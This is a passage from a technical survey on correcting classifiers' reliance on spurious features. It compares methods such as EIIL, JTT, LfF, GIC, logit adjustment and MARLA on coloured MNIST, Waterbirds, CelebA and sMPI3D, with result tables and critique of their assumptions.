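Lin and colleagues tested this prediction on two datasets. Ordinary coloured MNIST matches the process in which shape is core. They also built a version with the roles reversed, where the label follows the colour 85% of the time and shape is the spurious attribute. In both test sets, the spurious attribute agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They tested EIIL and learning from failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

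| Method | Environments recorded? | Coloured MNIST (shape core) | Mirror image (colour core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the core feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Each of the three methods without environments scores far below chance on one of the two datasets. On ordinary coloured MNIST, EIIL does about as well as IRM, so anyone who tested only that dataset would conclude that recorded environments are unnecessary. LfF assumes that the attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. This seems true of ordinary coloured MNIST, yet LfF scores 21.2% there, so a method can fail even when its assumption about the attribute holds.

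Creager and colleagues' own paper had already shown the weakness of EIIL. They varied the share of wrong labels in coloured MNIST, which controls how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10%, shape was a better predictor than colour, so ERM learned it and did well, but EIIL failed.

After these results from 2020 and 2022, Chen and colleagues ran a broader test in 2023 on artificial graphs with three classes. They varied whether the core part or the spurious part of the graph better predicted the label. CIGA is an earlier method for graphs. GALA, the paper's own method, compares graphs that an assistant model classifies correctly with those it misclassifies.

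| How often core / spurious part agrees with the label | ERM | EIIL | CIGA | GALA | Trained without the spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 60% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 80% / 70% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| 80% / 90% | 51.4% | 51.5% | 57.9% | 76.4% | 84.3% |
| 70% / 90% | 42.7% | 39.7% | 43.6% | 72.5% | 78.4% |

GALA does well whether the core or the spurious part is stronger. Chen and colleagues reconcile this with the theorem through a condition they call variation consistency, which requires the two parts to differ in how strongly they correlate with the label in every environment. They argue that this condition also resolves the example from *ZIN*.

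That doesn't seem right. If shape is core, it agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment, so colour is stronger in both. If colour is core, it agrees 85% of the time and shape agrees 80% or 70% of the time, so colour is again stronger in both. Both processes satisfy the condition and still produce the same pooled data, so any method must return the same model for both. GALA's guarantee has further assumptions, including that the size of the core part is known, and these may separate the cases. The four datasets also don't include an exact mirror pair, such as 70% / 90% together with 90% / 70%.

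### What the methods assume instead

A method that receives only inputs and labels needs an assumption to determine which feature to remove. Four assumptions are common, and each is false in some cases.

LfF and several later methods assume that the network learns the attribute first. EIIL also relies on this assumption when its reference model stops training early, which worked better on Waterbirds. The assumption was false in an experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues on digits with a faint extra pixel, where networks trained with SGD learned the digit first. A method that treated the first feature learned as the spurious one would have removed the digit.

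The assumption that **the attribute is easier** to learn than the task fails when the task itself is easy. Together with simplicity bias, this assumption is the usual reason for expecting a network to learn the attribute first. For example, suppose a classifier is trained to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, and most of the ripe ones in its training pictures belong to an unusually shaped variety. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and it is also the right feature to use.

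**The attribute is more strongly correlated with the label than the intended feature is.** EIIL needs something close to this assumption when its reference model is a fully trained ERM model. The assumption is false in the mirror image of coloured MNIST and arguably false in Waterbirds, where a clear view of the bird nearly always determines the label but the background agrees with the label only 95% of the time.

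Lin and colleagues show how much this matters using artificial data. The attribute agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other, or about 85% overall. When the core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, EIIL's accuracy on the worst of four test environments was 49.2%, compared with 25.8% for ERM. When it agreed 90% of the time, EIIL's accuracy was only 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ERM.

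Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), a 2021 method, groups the data into clusters and assumes that the attribute's link with the label changes more between clusters than the core feature's link does. Suppose a photographer signs most waterbird prints and few landbird prints, in the same proportions at every site and in every season. The signature's correlation with the label will be constant across clusters, but how well the bird's bill predicts the label may differ between a cluster of gulls and a cluster of ducks. HRM could then keep the signature and drop the bill.

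Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, object that such assumptions are hard to check, because a spurious feature can be anything that doesn't cause the label. Their method, TIVA, rests on a partly testable premise. TIVA searches the input for a property independent of the label and uses it to divide the data into environments. In bird photographs, this property might be brightness, if brightness is unrelated to the type of bird but birds appear against their typical backgrounds more often on bright days.

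TIVA provably finds the core features if such a property exists and is informative about every spurious feature, and if the data satisfy "faithfulness". Faithfulness means that variables are independent in the data only when the causal structure makes them so, and never because two effects cancel. Independence from the label can be tested, but faithfulness is an assumption about how the data arose. TIVA therefore also adds an assumption, though a more general one than a guess about the attribute. It can't help in the digit example, where shape and colour both correlate with the label and there is no other property to use.

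### Side variables such as time and place

Lin and colleagues' remedy uses a side variable z recorded with each example, such as the date, location or temperature. Their method, ZIN, learns a division d(z) of the data into environments. It chooses the division to maximize the IRM-style penalty and trains the model to minimize the total loss.

The method requires z to satisfy two conditions. The conditional entropy H(y | ·) measures the uncertainty about the label y that remains once another quantity is known.

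1. For every division d, H(y | core, d(z)) = H(y | core). Once the core features are known, the side variable adds nothing about the label.
2. For every spurious feature s there is a division d for which H(y | s) − H(y | s, d(z)) is at least some constant C > 0. The side variable reveals that the feature's link with the label is unstable.

In the digit example with shape as the core feature, the environment would be a suitable side variable. The uncertainty about the label given the shape is 0.811 bits whether or not the environment is known. Given the colour, knowing the environment reduces the uncertainty from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This difference is small, so detecting it reliably would take a fair amount of data.

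Lin and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for the method to select exactly the core features. They also prove that both conditions are necessary, because if either fails, some wrong set of features achieves a lower loss than the right one. Dividing the examples by label, or by input and label together, breaks the first condition, and EIIL divides them this way. The proofs cover choosing from a list of features and linear mixtures of features, but not a neural network that must learn features from pixels.

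Choosing the side variable z takes knowledge of the subject, because z must not be a cause or an effect of the label. For bird photographs, the date is a doubtful choice because a blurred bird may be more likely to be a duck during the migration season. A location near the coast has the same problem. The camera's serial number might be a better choice, provided the photographers didn't specialise in one type of bird.

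On CelebA, Lin and colleagues trained models to detect smiling, with gender as the attribute, and gave ZIN other annotations as side variables. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM reached 47.6%, and IRM reached 75.0% with the gender labels. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which smiling may well produce, so the method can apparently tolerate some violation of the first condition. Another was blond hair, which is linked to gender, and a developer who didn't suspect gender might not have collected that annotation.

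Recorded environments don't guarantee success either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for a linear model, no amount of data will identify the core features if the spurious correlation is equally strong in every environment. For example, two hospitals that use the same metal token in the same way are no more informative than one. When the strength varies, the number of examples needed grows with 1/γ², where γ measures the variation between environments, so halving γ quadruples the number needed.

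Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and comparing the highest and lowest values. When each variable is coded as +1 or −1 and shape is the core feature, the correlation for colour ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, while that for shape stays at 0.5. If no feature's correlation varies much, they recommend collecting data from more varied sources before collecting more from the same ones.

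Their benchmark results support this less clearly than their theory does. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity one. But the researchers created the high-diversity setting by removing the bias that the environments shared, and ERM also improved, from 68% to 84%. Most of IRM's gain therefore probably comes from a weaker correlation in the training data.

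Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find the core feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm could. The result concerns the worst case and depends on an unproved assumption that a related search problem is hard. Even so, it means a method's failure doesn't prove that the data lack the necessary information.

### A second set of data with a different mix

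Side variables divide one dataset. A developer may instead have a second dataset in which the attribute goes with the label more or less often. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use such comparison data to guess the attribute. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier whose output â is a pseudo-label, a guess that stands in for the missing attribute record. Training maximises

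I(y; â) + γ · KL( P_train(y | â) ‖ P_comparison(y | â) )

The mutual information I(y; â) is large when the guess and the label are strongly associated in the training data. The KL divergence is large when the relation between guess and label differs between the two datasets. The weight γ is a hyperparameter and is unrelated to the γ of Zhou and colleagues. A developer can pass the resulting groups to any method that needs group labels.

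In principle, this resolves the digit example. Suppose environment 2 is the training set and environment 1 is the comparison set. If colour is core, the divergence is zero for colour and 0.028 for shape, which correctly marks shape as the attribute. But colour has much more mutual information with the label (0.270 against 0.082), so in a choice between the two, GIC would pick shape only if γ were above about 6.7. With a lower γ, a developer would get the wrong attribute even though the data are enough to identify the right one.

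Han and Zou name three sources of comparison data: a labelled validation set, unlabelled examples from where the model will be used, and a resampled version of the training set that contains more of the examples ERM gets wrong. The third source adds no information because it is a function of the same inputs and labels, so Theorem 1 applies to it. It also relies on the assumption that ERM's mistakes mark the minority groups. Unlabelled examples do add information, but GIC must then compare the inputs themselves, which can differ for reasons other than the mix of groups, such as a new camera. If the comparison set has the same mix of groups as the training set, GIC reduces to guessing groups with an ERM model.

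With a labelled comparison set and a training method that blends pairs of images, GIC reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on Waterbirds, 89.4% on CelebA and 72.5% on CivilComments. EIIL scored 77.2%, 81.7% and 67.0%. Without the comparison labels, GIC lost at most about one point. These results warrant caution because Han and Zou used a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training, and because the evenly split Waterbirds validation set gave GIC a contrast that an ordinary held-out set would lack. The CelebA result is better evidence for the method, since its comparison and training sets have similar mixes.

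### Pairs that differ only in the attribute

A few well-chosen pairs of examples can replace environments altogether. Surner and colleagues train the model on the same kind of pairs that they use to measure reliance, such as one digit in two colours. For portraits, an image editor can make a pair by changing the person's gender. Their method, invariance pair guidance (IPG), often needs pairs amounting to less than 3% of the training data. Each training step makes two updates:

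1. The first update reduces the difference between the model's internal representations of the two members of each pair. An added term keeps examples with different labels apart, since otherwise the model could satisfy the requirement by treating all inputs alike.
2. The second update reduces the ordinary classification loss. If the share of pairs with conflicting predictions is above a threshold, the method shrinks this update to a fixed fraction of the first.

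IPG doesn't need minority examples in the training set, so it can work even when the correlation is perfect. Its information comes from whoever made the pairs. By presenting a red 3 and a green 3 as equivalent, that person declares colour irrelevant, which the pooled data in the digit example leave open. IPG therefore addresses a different problem, correcting a model when the attribute is known but its value hasn't been recorded for most examples. Surner and colleagues say that they take the pairs as given, from experts or from generated edits.

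### Whether real data favour the usual assumptions

Theorem 1 establishes that a rival explanation always exists, but not that it is equally plausible. For Waterbirds, the rival is a world in which the scenery determines the label and the bird's appearance is then adjusted to fit, an explanation nobody would take seriously. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about molecules, arguing that the way chemists collect data makes it unlikely that a small functional group and the molecule's scaffold would swap roles as the stronger and weaker predictor. If spurious features in practice are nearly always the easy ones, a method that removes easy features will usually be right, and Theorem 1 will matter little to most developers.

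Success on the standard benchmarks is poor evidence for this reply. Researchers adopted Waterbirds and CelebA largely because ERM does badly on them, so results on these datasets can't show how often ERM relies on the attribute in other datasets.

Tests are more informative when nobody designed the data to contain a particular spurious correlation, and the results of such tests are mixed. Lin and colleagues trained models to identify land cover from satellite measurements outside Africa and tested them in Africa. EIIL scored 64.8% and ERM 58.3%, so the assumption seems to have held. When they predicted the prices of newer houses from data on older ones, EIIL's squared error was twice that of ERM. In tests by Chen and colleagues on six collections of drug-binding data, EIIL scored lower than ERM on five. Most of those gaps are within the variation between runs, but on one collection EIIL scored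 64.2 and ERM 76.4. These tests may involve changes other than a correlation shift, so a bad result doesn't prove that EIIL removed the wrong feature.

Better evidence would come from real tasks chosen before anyone knew how ERM performed on them. Researchers would then record the candidate attributes and count how often the spurious one was easier, stronger or learned first. They could also test each new method on a mirrored version of its own benchmark, as Lin and colleagues did with coloured MNIST, to find out which assumption the method depends on.

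A single project needs much less, if it can get labelled examples from a place where the correlation has changed. In the digit example, a model that follows the wrong feature has 10% accuracy in use, while one that follows the right feature has at least 75%. Twenty labelled pictures would almost always be enough to tell them apart.

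## Inferring the hidden attribute from the model's errors

When only inputs and labels are available, most correction methods get their information about the attribute from a model's mistakes. A model that relies on the background mostly goes wrong on pictures where the background and the bird disagree, so its mistakes point to minority examples even though nobody has recorded the background. The usual procedure has three steps:

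1. Train a first model in a way that makes it rely on the attribute.
2. Treat the training examples with wrong predictions or high losses as probable minority examples.
3. Train a second model that gives those examples more weight.

The developer doesn't need to know what the attribute is. But Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't determine which feature is spurious, so the procedure depends on the assumption that the first model learns the attribute in preference to the core feature.

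### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, gave the procedure its simplest form. JTT trains an ordinary ERM model for T epochs (passes through the training data) and collects the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set E. It then trains a second model to minimise

λ · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over examples in E + Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all others

In practice, the second training set contains λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example. With λ = 1, training on this set is ERM.

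The stopping time T matters because a network that trains for long enough fits nearly every training example, which leaves the error set almost empty. A network stopped too soon also makes many mistakes on the majority. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried T between 20 and 100 epochs. The second model's worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, averaged over four datasets. Average accuracy fell, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ with group-labelled validation data, so these results still depend on some knowledge of the attribute.

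They also tried updating the error set with the second model's own mistakes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they updated it every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. Once the second model relies less on the attribute, its mistakes are presumably less useful for identifying minority examples.

### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had used the same idea a year earlier, training two networks side by side and continuously updating the weight on each example.

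They first checked when a correlation does harm. In their coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in 99% of the training images, and colour is unrelated to the digit in the test images. Networks trained to name the digit got 50.3% of the test images right, compared with 96.4% for networks trained on uncorrelated data. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious attribute, networks got 99.97% right after training on the correlated data and 100% after training on uncorrelated data. The correlation did harm only when the attribute was easier to learn than the label.

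The training losses differed in the same way. In the harmful case, the loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only when the majority loss was close to zero. In the harmless case, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. A network's errors therefore reveal little about an attribute the network doesn't rely on, though in that case there is also little to correct.

Learning from Failure (LfF) exaggerates this early preference. Its first network minimises the generalised cross-entropy

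(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the ordinary loss, −ln p. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence on training, and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The first network therefore concentrates on examples it already gets right, which early in training are mostly majority examples.

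The second network minimises the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks on that example. Suppose that for a waterbird on land the first network gives the right label a probability of 5% and the second gives it 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, the weight is only 0.09.

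On coloured MNIST at a correlation of 99.5%, LfF raised accuracy on the uncorrelated test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses the attribute labels, reached 59.7%. LfF did less well on photographs. Liu and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 78.0% for LfF and 86.7% for JTT.

### How many of the errors are minority examples

Garg and colleagues derive the share of minority examples in the error set from two quantities. One is the correlation strength ρ. The other is ε, the probability that the first model's prediction departs from the attribute, which they take to be the same in every group. With two labels there are two cases:

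- In a majority group the attribute agrees with the label, so the model is wrong only when it departs from the attribute. This has probability ε.
- In a minority group the attribute disagrees with the label, so the model is wrong whenever it follows the attribute. This has probability 1 − ε.

Minority examples make up a share 1 − ρ of the data. Bayes' rule then gives

P(minority | error) = P(error | minority) · P(minority) / P(error)

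= (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For 1,000 training examples, this works out as follows.

| ρ | ε | Majority errors | Minority errors | Minority share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 33% |

Errors in the majority groups cause nearly all of the loss in purity, because those groups are so large. When ε rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the error set loses only nine minority examples but gains 171 majority ones. A stronger correlation also lowers purity, because it leaves fewer minority examples in the data, so the error set is less pure in the datasets where reliance on the attribute is usually worst. Even at ε = 0.20, though, minority examples make up 17% of the error set, more than three times their share of the data.

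In practice ε differs between groups. The least-squares classifier in the worked example with two features misclassifies 1.7% of majority examples and 76.8% of minority examples, so 70% of its errors are minority examples. If training stops after the first step of gradient descent, the share is 78%, which supports JTT's early stopping.

Liu and colleagues used the attribute labels afterwards to check what JTT's error set contained on Waterbirds. Their figures imply roughly the counts below. The last column shows how many pictures of each group the second model would be trained on per epoch with λ = 50, the value Garg and colleagues give for their JTT run on Waterbirds.

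| Group | Training images | In the error set | Copies with λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,700 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 7,700 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 3,600 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 2,500 |

Only about 45% of the error set comes from the minority groups. More than half are waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gets these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label. The same happens on CelebA, where blond women make up about three-quarters of the error set. A model's errors therefore pick out examples with rare labels as well as examples from minority groups.

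This impurity helps. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. This may be because removing them would reverse the correlation between background and bird. With λ = 50 and the full error set, the background agrees with the bird in about 65% of the copies, down from 95%. Without the waterbirds on water, only 23% of the copies with a water background would show waterbirds, compared with 40% of those with a land background.

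The specific pictures in the error set matter much less. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random picture from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT seems to work mainly by changing the mix of groups rather than by finding especially informative pictures.

### What wrong labels do to the signal

The formula assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Suppose a share ν of them are wrong at random, and a landbird on land is labeled "waterbird". Its background disagrees with its label, as it does for a real waterbird on land. The first model predicts "landbird", so the picture goes into the error set.

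If a fraction ν of the labels is wrong, the same derivation gives the same formula with ε + ν − 2εν in place of ε. At ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the minority share of the errors falls from 72% with no wrong labels to 42% with 5% wrong labels and 29% with 10%.

Reweighting then increases the influence of the wrong labels. If the first model follows the attribute exactly and 5% of the labels are wrong, half the error set is mislabelled. To remove the correlation between the background and the recorded label, each error needs a weight of about 9.5. The wrong labels then make up 25% of the total weight in the second model's training data.

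Nam and colleagues point to earlier work showing that networks learn randomly labelled examples late in training, as they do minority examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues observe that if a network's real task is to predict the attribute, minority examples are mislabelled data. The generalised cross-entropy in LfF comes from research on training with noisy labels, where the aim was to ignore mislabelled examples. High loss alone can't distinguish a waterbird in a forest from a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, though a person looking at the pictures usually can.

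Label noise may also help explain why LfF did well on the coloured MNIST of Nam and colleagues, where the digit determines the label, but scored only 21.2% in the test by Lin and colleagues, where a quarter of the labels contradict the digit's shape.

### Variations on the easy–hard split

JTT needs a network whose training was stopped at the right moment, which a developer who receives a finished model doesn't have. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) starts from the finished model. Its method, EVaLS, computes the model's losses on held-out data, selects the k examples with the highest losses and the k with the lowest for each label, and fits a new last layer to these examples. As in DFR, the aim is a set with balanced groups, but EVaLS uses high loss as a proxy for belonging to the minority and low loss as a proxy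 for belonging to the majority.

Ghaznavi and colleagues prove conditions under which such a selection can be balanced, assuming that the model's scores for the minority and majority examples of a label each follow a Gaussian distribution. Balance is always possible if the minority scores are more spread out. Otherwise, the two means must be far enough apart. For example, if the minority makes up 5% of the label's examples and the standard deviations are 1 for the minority and 2 for the majority, the means must differ by at least 3.7. The theorem allows different numbers of examples from the two ends, but EVaLS takes k from each end for simplicity.

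An advantage of using losses is that they can reflect several attributes at once. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images that combine a photograph, which determines the label, with a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing. Both the type of the added picture and its colour correlated with the label. When colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, DFR with labels for type only had a worst-group accuracy 34.6 points below that of DFR with labels for both attributes. EVaLS, without any attribute labels, did better than DFR with labels for type only. Ghaznavi and colleagues warn that EVaLS may perform poorly on small datasets, because few examples are selected for training the last layer.

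Garg and colleagues make the split a permanent part of the classifier. After a brief first round of training, their neural classification tree divides the examples of each label into those it got right and those it got wrong. With two labels this gives four outputs, such as "easy landbird" and "hard landbird", and the highest output determines the predicted label. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird output captured 82% of the landbirds on water, so a user can see whether the model classified a new picture as an easy or a hard example. The method depends on the first-round errors reflecting the hidden attribute. On the digit dataset with few eights, where ERM shows only a mild simplicity bias, the tree's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, about the same as ERM's 93.9%.

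Their theoretical argument for separate outputs is less convincing. In the two-feature model, no single linear classifier can have a worst-group error below 15.9%, while two specialists, one for majority and one for minority examples, would each have an error of 1.3%. The specialists do better because they treat the attribute as evidence for opposite labels. But choosing the right specialist for a new picture requires knowing whether its background agrees with its label. Since the background is visible, knowing this would already reveal the label.

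Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProME* that a split taken from a separate first model may not fit the features that the second model learns. ProME instead takes the split from the network it is correcting. It compares the network's representation of each example with the average representation of each label. The example's margin is its similarity to the average for its own label minus its similarity to the nearest other average. ProME divides the data at the median margin into two environments and continues training with a penalty like that of IRM.

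A median split is much coarser than an error set. At ρ = 0.95, minority examples can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. But the penalty only needs the correlation to differ between the environments, and here it could be 0.90 in one half and 1.00 in the other. ProME finally refits the last layer on validation data with group labels, so it still needs those labels.

### Logit adjustment with a stand-in for the attribute

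Weighting changes how much each example counts. Tsirigotis and colleagues instead change what the network has to explain. A network normally produces one score, or logit, for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. If the attribute is known, logit adjustment adds a term to each score during training:

p(y | x, a) ∝ exp( h(x)_y + ln p̂(y | a) )

Here h(x)_y is the network's own score for label y, and p̂(y | a) is the share of training examples with attribute a that have label y. After training, the developer uses h without the added term.

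In the Waterbirds training set, 85.2% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, so the added terms favour "waterbird" by ln(0.852 / 0.148) = 1.75. On land they favour "landbird" by 4.13. To classify a waterbird on land correctly, the network's own scores must therefore favour "waterbird" by more than 4.13. The added terms already account for the correlation between background and label, so the network gains nothing by learning it again. Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that this training maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, provided the adjusted model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

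When the attribute is hidden, they replace it with the predictions of a deliberately limited model:

1. Train an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into features, without any labels. It learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar features.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and train a single linear layer on its features to predict the label. Its prediction b(x) is the stand-in for the attribute.
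3. For each label, average the linear model's predicted probabilities over the training examples with that label. This gives a table of how often each label goes with each prediction, and from it p̂(y | b).
4. Start a new network from the same encoder and train all of it with the scores h(x)_y + η · ln p̂(y | b(x)), where η sets the strength of the adjustment.
5. Drop the added term and use h(x) to make predictions.

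The method uses the limited model's errors through the table in step 3. If that model made no errors and was fully confident, p̂(y | b) would be 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The adjusted model would then be right regardless of h, and the new network would have nothing to learn. The limited model therefore has to be a weak classifier. On Waterbirds, where the encoder was a network already trained on ImageNet, the chosen linear layer had trained for only 50 steps.

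Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the method on small photographs in which each type of object usually came with one type of image corruption. When 99% of the training images followed this pattern, the method reached a group-balanced accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 25.8% for ERM and 38.3% for group DRO. Pretraining the encoder helped, but on this dataset it made little difference without the logit adjustment.

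### MARLA

A correction can do harm if it changes more of the model than it needs to. MARLA (misclassification aware rank-limited adaptation), from Gourabathina and colleagues, uses the model's errors to determine both the weights of the examples and the directions in which the last layer may change.

1. Train an ERM model on 80% of the training data and set the other 20% aside for adaptation.
2. For each adaptation example i, find the probability pᵢ that the model gives to the recorded label, and compute the weight μᵢ = exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)) / Σ exp(γ(1 − pⱼ)), where the sum runs over all adaptation examples.
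3. Record each example's features zᵢ, a list of d numbers, and compute their weighted mean z̄ and weighted covariance Σ μᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ.
4. Find the k directions in which the weighted features vary most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and they form the columns of a matrix V.
5. Keep the model fixed and add a correction to its scores: f_new(x) = f(x) + AᵀVᵀz(x). The matrix A has k rows and one column per label. It starts at zero and is the only thing that MARLA trains, using the weighted loss.

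The rank k is the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. A ResNet-50 network, the usual choice for Waterbirds, has 2,048 features, so a full last layer for two labels has 4,096 weights. With k = 5, the correction has ten weights. Gourabathina and colleagues consider values of k for which the chosen directions account for 50% to 90% of the weighted variance.

The weights are bounded, whereas the ordinary loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. With γ = 3, no example can have more than about 20 times the weight of another. This limits the influence of a single mislabelled picture, but not the combined influence of many.

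Gourabathina and colleagues tested both parts of the method on artificial data in which each of K minority groups needed its own direction. Worst-group accuracy recovered once k reached K. When they chose the directions from the unweighted features, no value of k helped, because the main directions reflected the majority and irrelevant variation. On real data, MARLA's worst-group accuracy was 90.1% on Waterbirds and 75.3% on CheXpert, compared with 82.0% and 56.4% for a version that could change the entire last layer.

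The next table gives published results obtained without group labels in training or validation. The figures for JTT and the first row for EVaLS come from reruns by Gourabathina and colleagues. DPE (diverse prototypical ensembles) combines several classifiers that represent each label by typical examples.

| Method | Figures from | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
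| ERM | Gourabathina and colleagues | 69.1% | 57.6% | 95.0% |
| JTT | Gourabathina and colleagues | 71.2% | 48.3% | 95.9% |
| EVaLS | Gourabathina and colleagues | 80.7% | 58.3% | 79.0% |
| EVaLS | Ghaznavi and colleagues | 88.4% | 85.3% | not given |
| Logit adjustment with a stand-in | Tsirigotis and colleagues | 86.1% | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Neural classification tree | Garg and colleagues | 88.0% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
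| DPE | Gourabathina and colleagues | 91.0% | 81.9% | 89.8% |
| MARLA | Gourabathina and colleagues | 90.1% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

In the comparison published with MARLA, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Its lead on CelebA depends on which figures are used, because three other methods have higher published scores there and the two results for EVaLS differ by 27 points. MARLA's clearer advantage is that it kept average accuracy at 95.2%, slightly above ERM's. Its gains on hospital records were smaller, from 72.1% to 78.2% on MIMIC-IV and from 93.3% to 94.2% on GRACE.

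The Waterbirds result is also somewhat easier to achieve than it looks, because Gourabathina and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the worst label in the validation set, where backgrounds are evenly split. However, the adaptation data came from the skewed training set. A fifth of that set would contain only about 11 waterbirds on land and 37 landbirds on water, so the correction learned from very few minority examples.

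Gourabathina and colleagues state three limits. A low probability for the recorded label may come from wrong labels, poisoned data or badly calibrated confidence rather than a neglected group. The relevant failures must also occur in the adaptation data and be concentrated in a few directions. And because MARLA changes only the last layer, it can't recover a core feature that the network encoded poorly or never learned.

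### Combinations that never occur in training

Weighting can't help a group that is missing from the training data, because the error set can't contain any examples of it. sMPI3D, a robotic-arm test by Tsirigotis and colleagues, measures how well methods handle this case. The arm's objects come in six shapes and six colours. The task is to name the shape, and colour is the spurious attribute.

For each shape, the training set contains only C of the six colours. Every shape and every colour is equally common, so each colour also occurs with C shapes. With C = 2, knowing the colour narrows the possible shapes from six to two. The 180,000 training images and 18,000 validation images contain only the permitted combinations, while the 54,000 test images are spread evenly over all 36 combinations. Tsirigotis and colleagues generated five different selections for each value of C and averaged the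 results. The table gives group-balanced accuracy. Logit correction is an earlier method that trains its biased model alongside the main one.

| Method | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO (with attribute labels) | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
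| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| Logit adjustment with a stand-in | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

ERM's accuracy is close to the share of combinations that appeared in training. It seems to classify nearly everything correctly in the familiar combinations and almost nothing in the new ones. With C = 2, its score is well below what random guessing on the new combinations would give, presumably because it predicts a shape that appeared in that colour during training. Group DRO and JTT do no better, even though group DRO has the attribute labels. Logit correction also fails, except with C = 5, where only one colour per shape is missing.

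The method of Tsirigotis and colleagues improves on ERM at every level. Its accuracy on new combinations is at least 39% with C = 2 and 88% with C = 5, even if it is right on every familiar combination.

In principle, logit adjustment can help here because it doesn't need examples of the missing groups. If red objects are always cubes or spheres in training, the added term rules out the other four shapes for red pictures. The network's own scores then only have to separate red cubes from red spheres, which requires using the shape. This would fail with C = 1 because the colour would determine the label, leaving the network nothing to learn.

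But Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the improvement over the other methods to the pretrained encoder, which had learned from the training images without their labels. The adjustment probably isn't the main reason, because the stand-in was a poor guess at the colour. The method did much better when they gave it the true colours instead.

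## Naming the attribute and testing whether the model uses it

Most of the methods in the previous section don't require the developer to know what the attribute is, but other methods start by naming it. The developer collects candidate attributes, has a person or a model judge which ones are irrelevant to the task, tests whether the classifier relies on those, and corrects it for the ones it uses. Judging relevance adds information that the inputs and labels don't contain. In the digit example, shape and colour explained the training data equally well, but anyone who knows that the task is to read digits can tell that colour is the spurious attribute.

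### Proposing rules and filtering them

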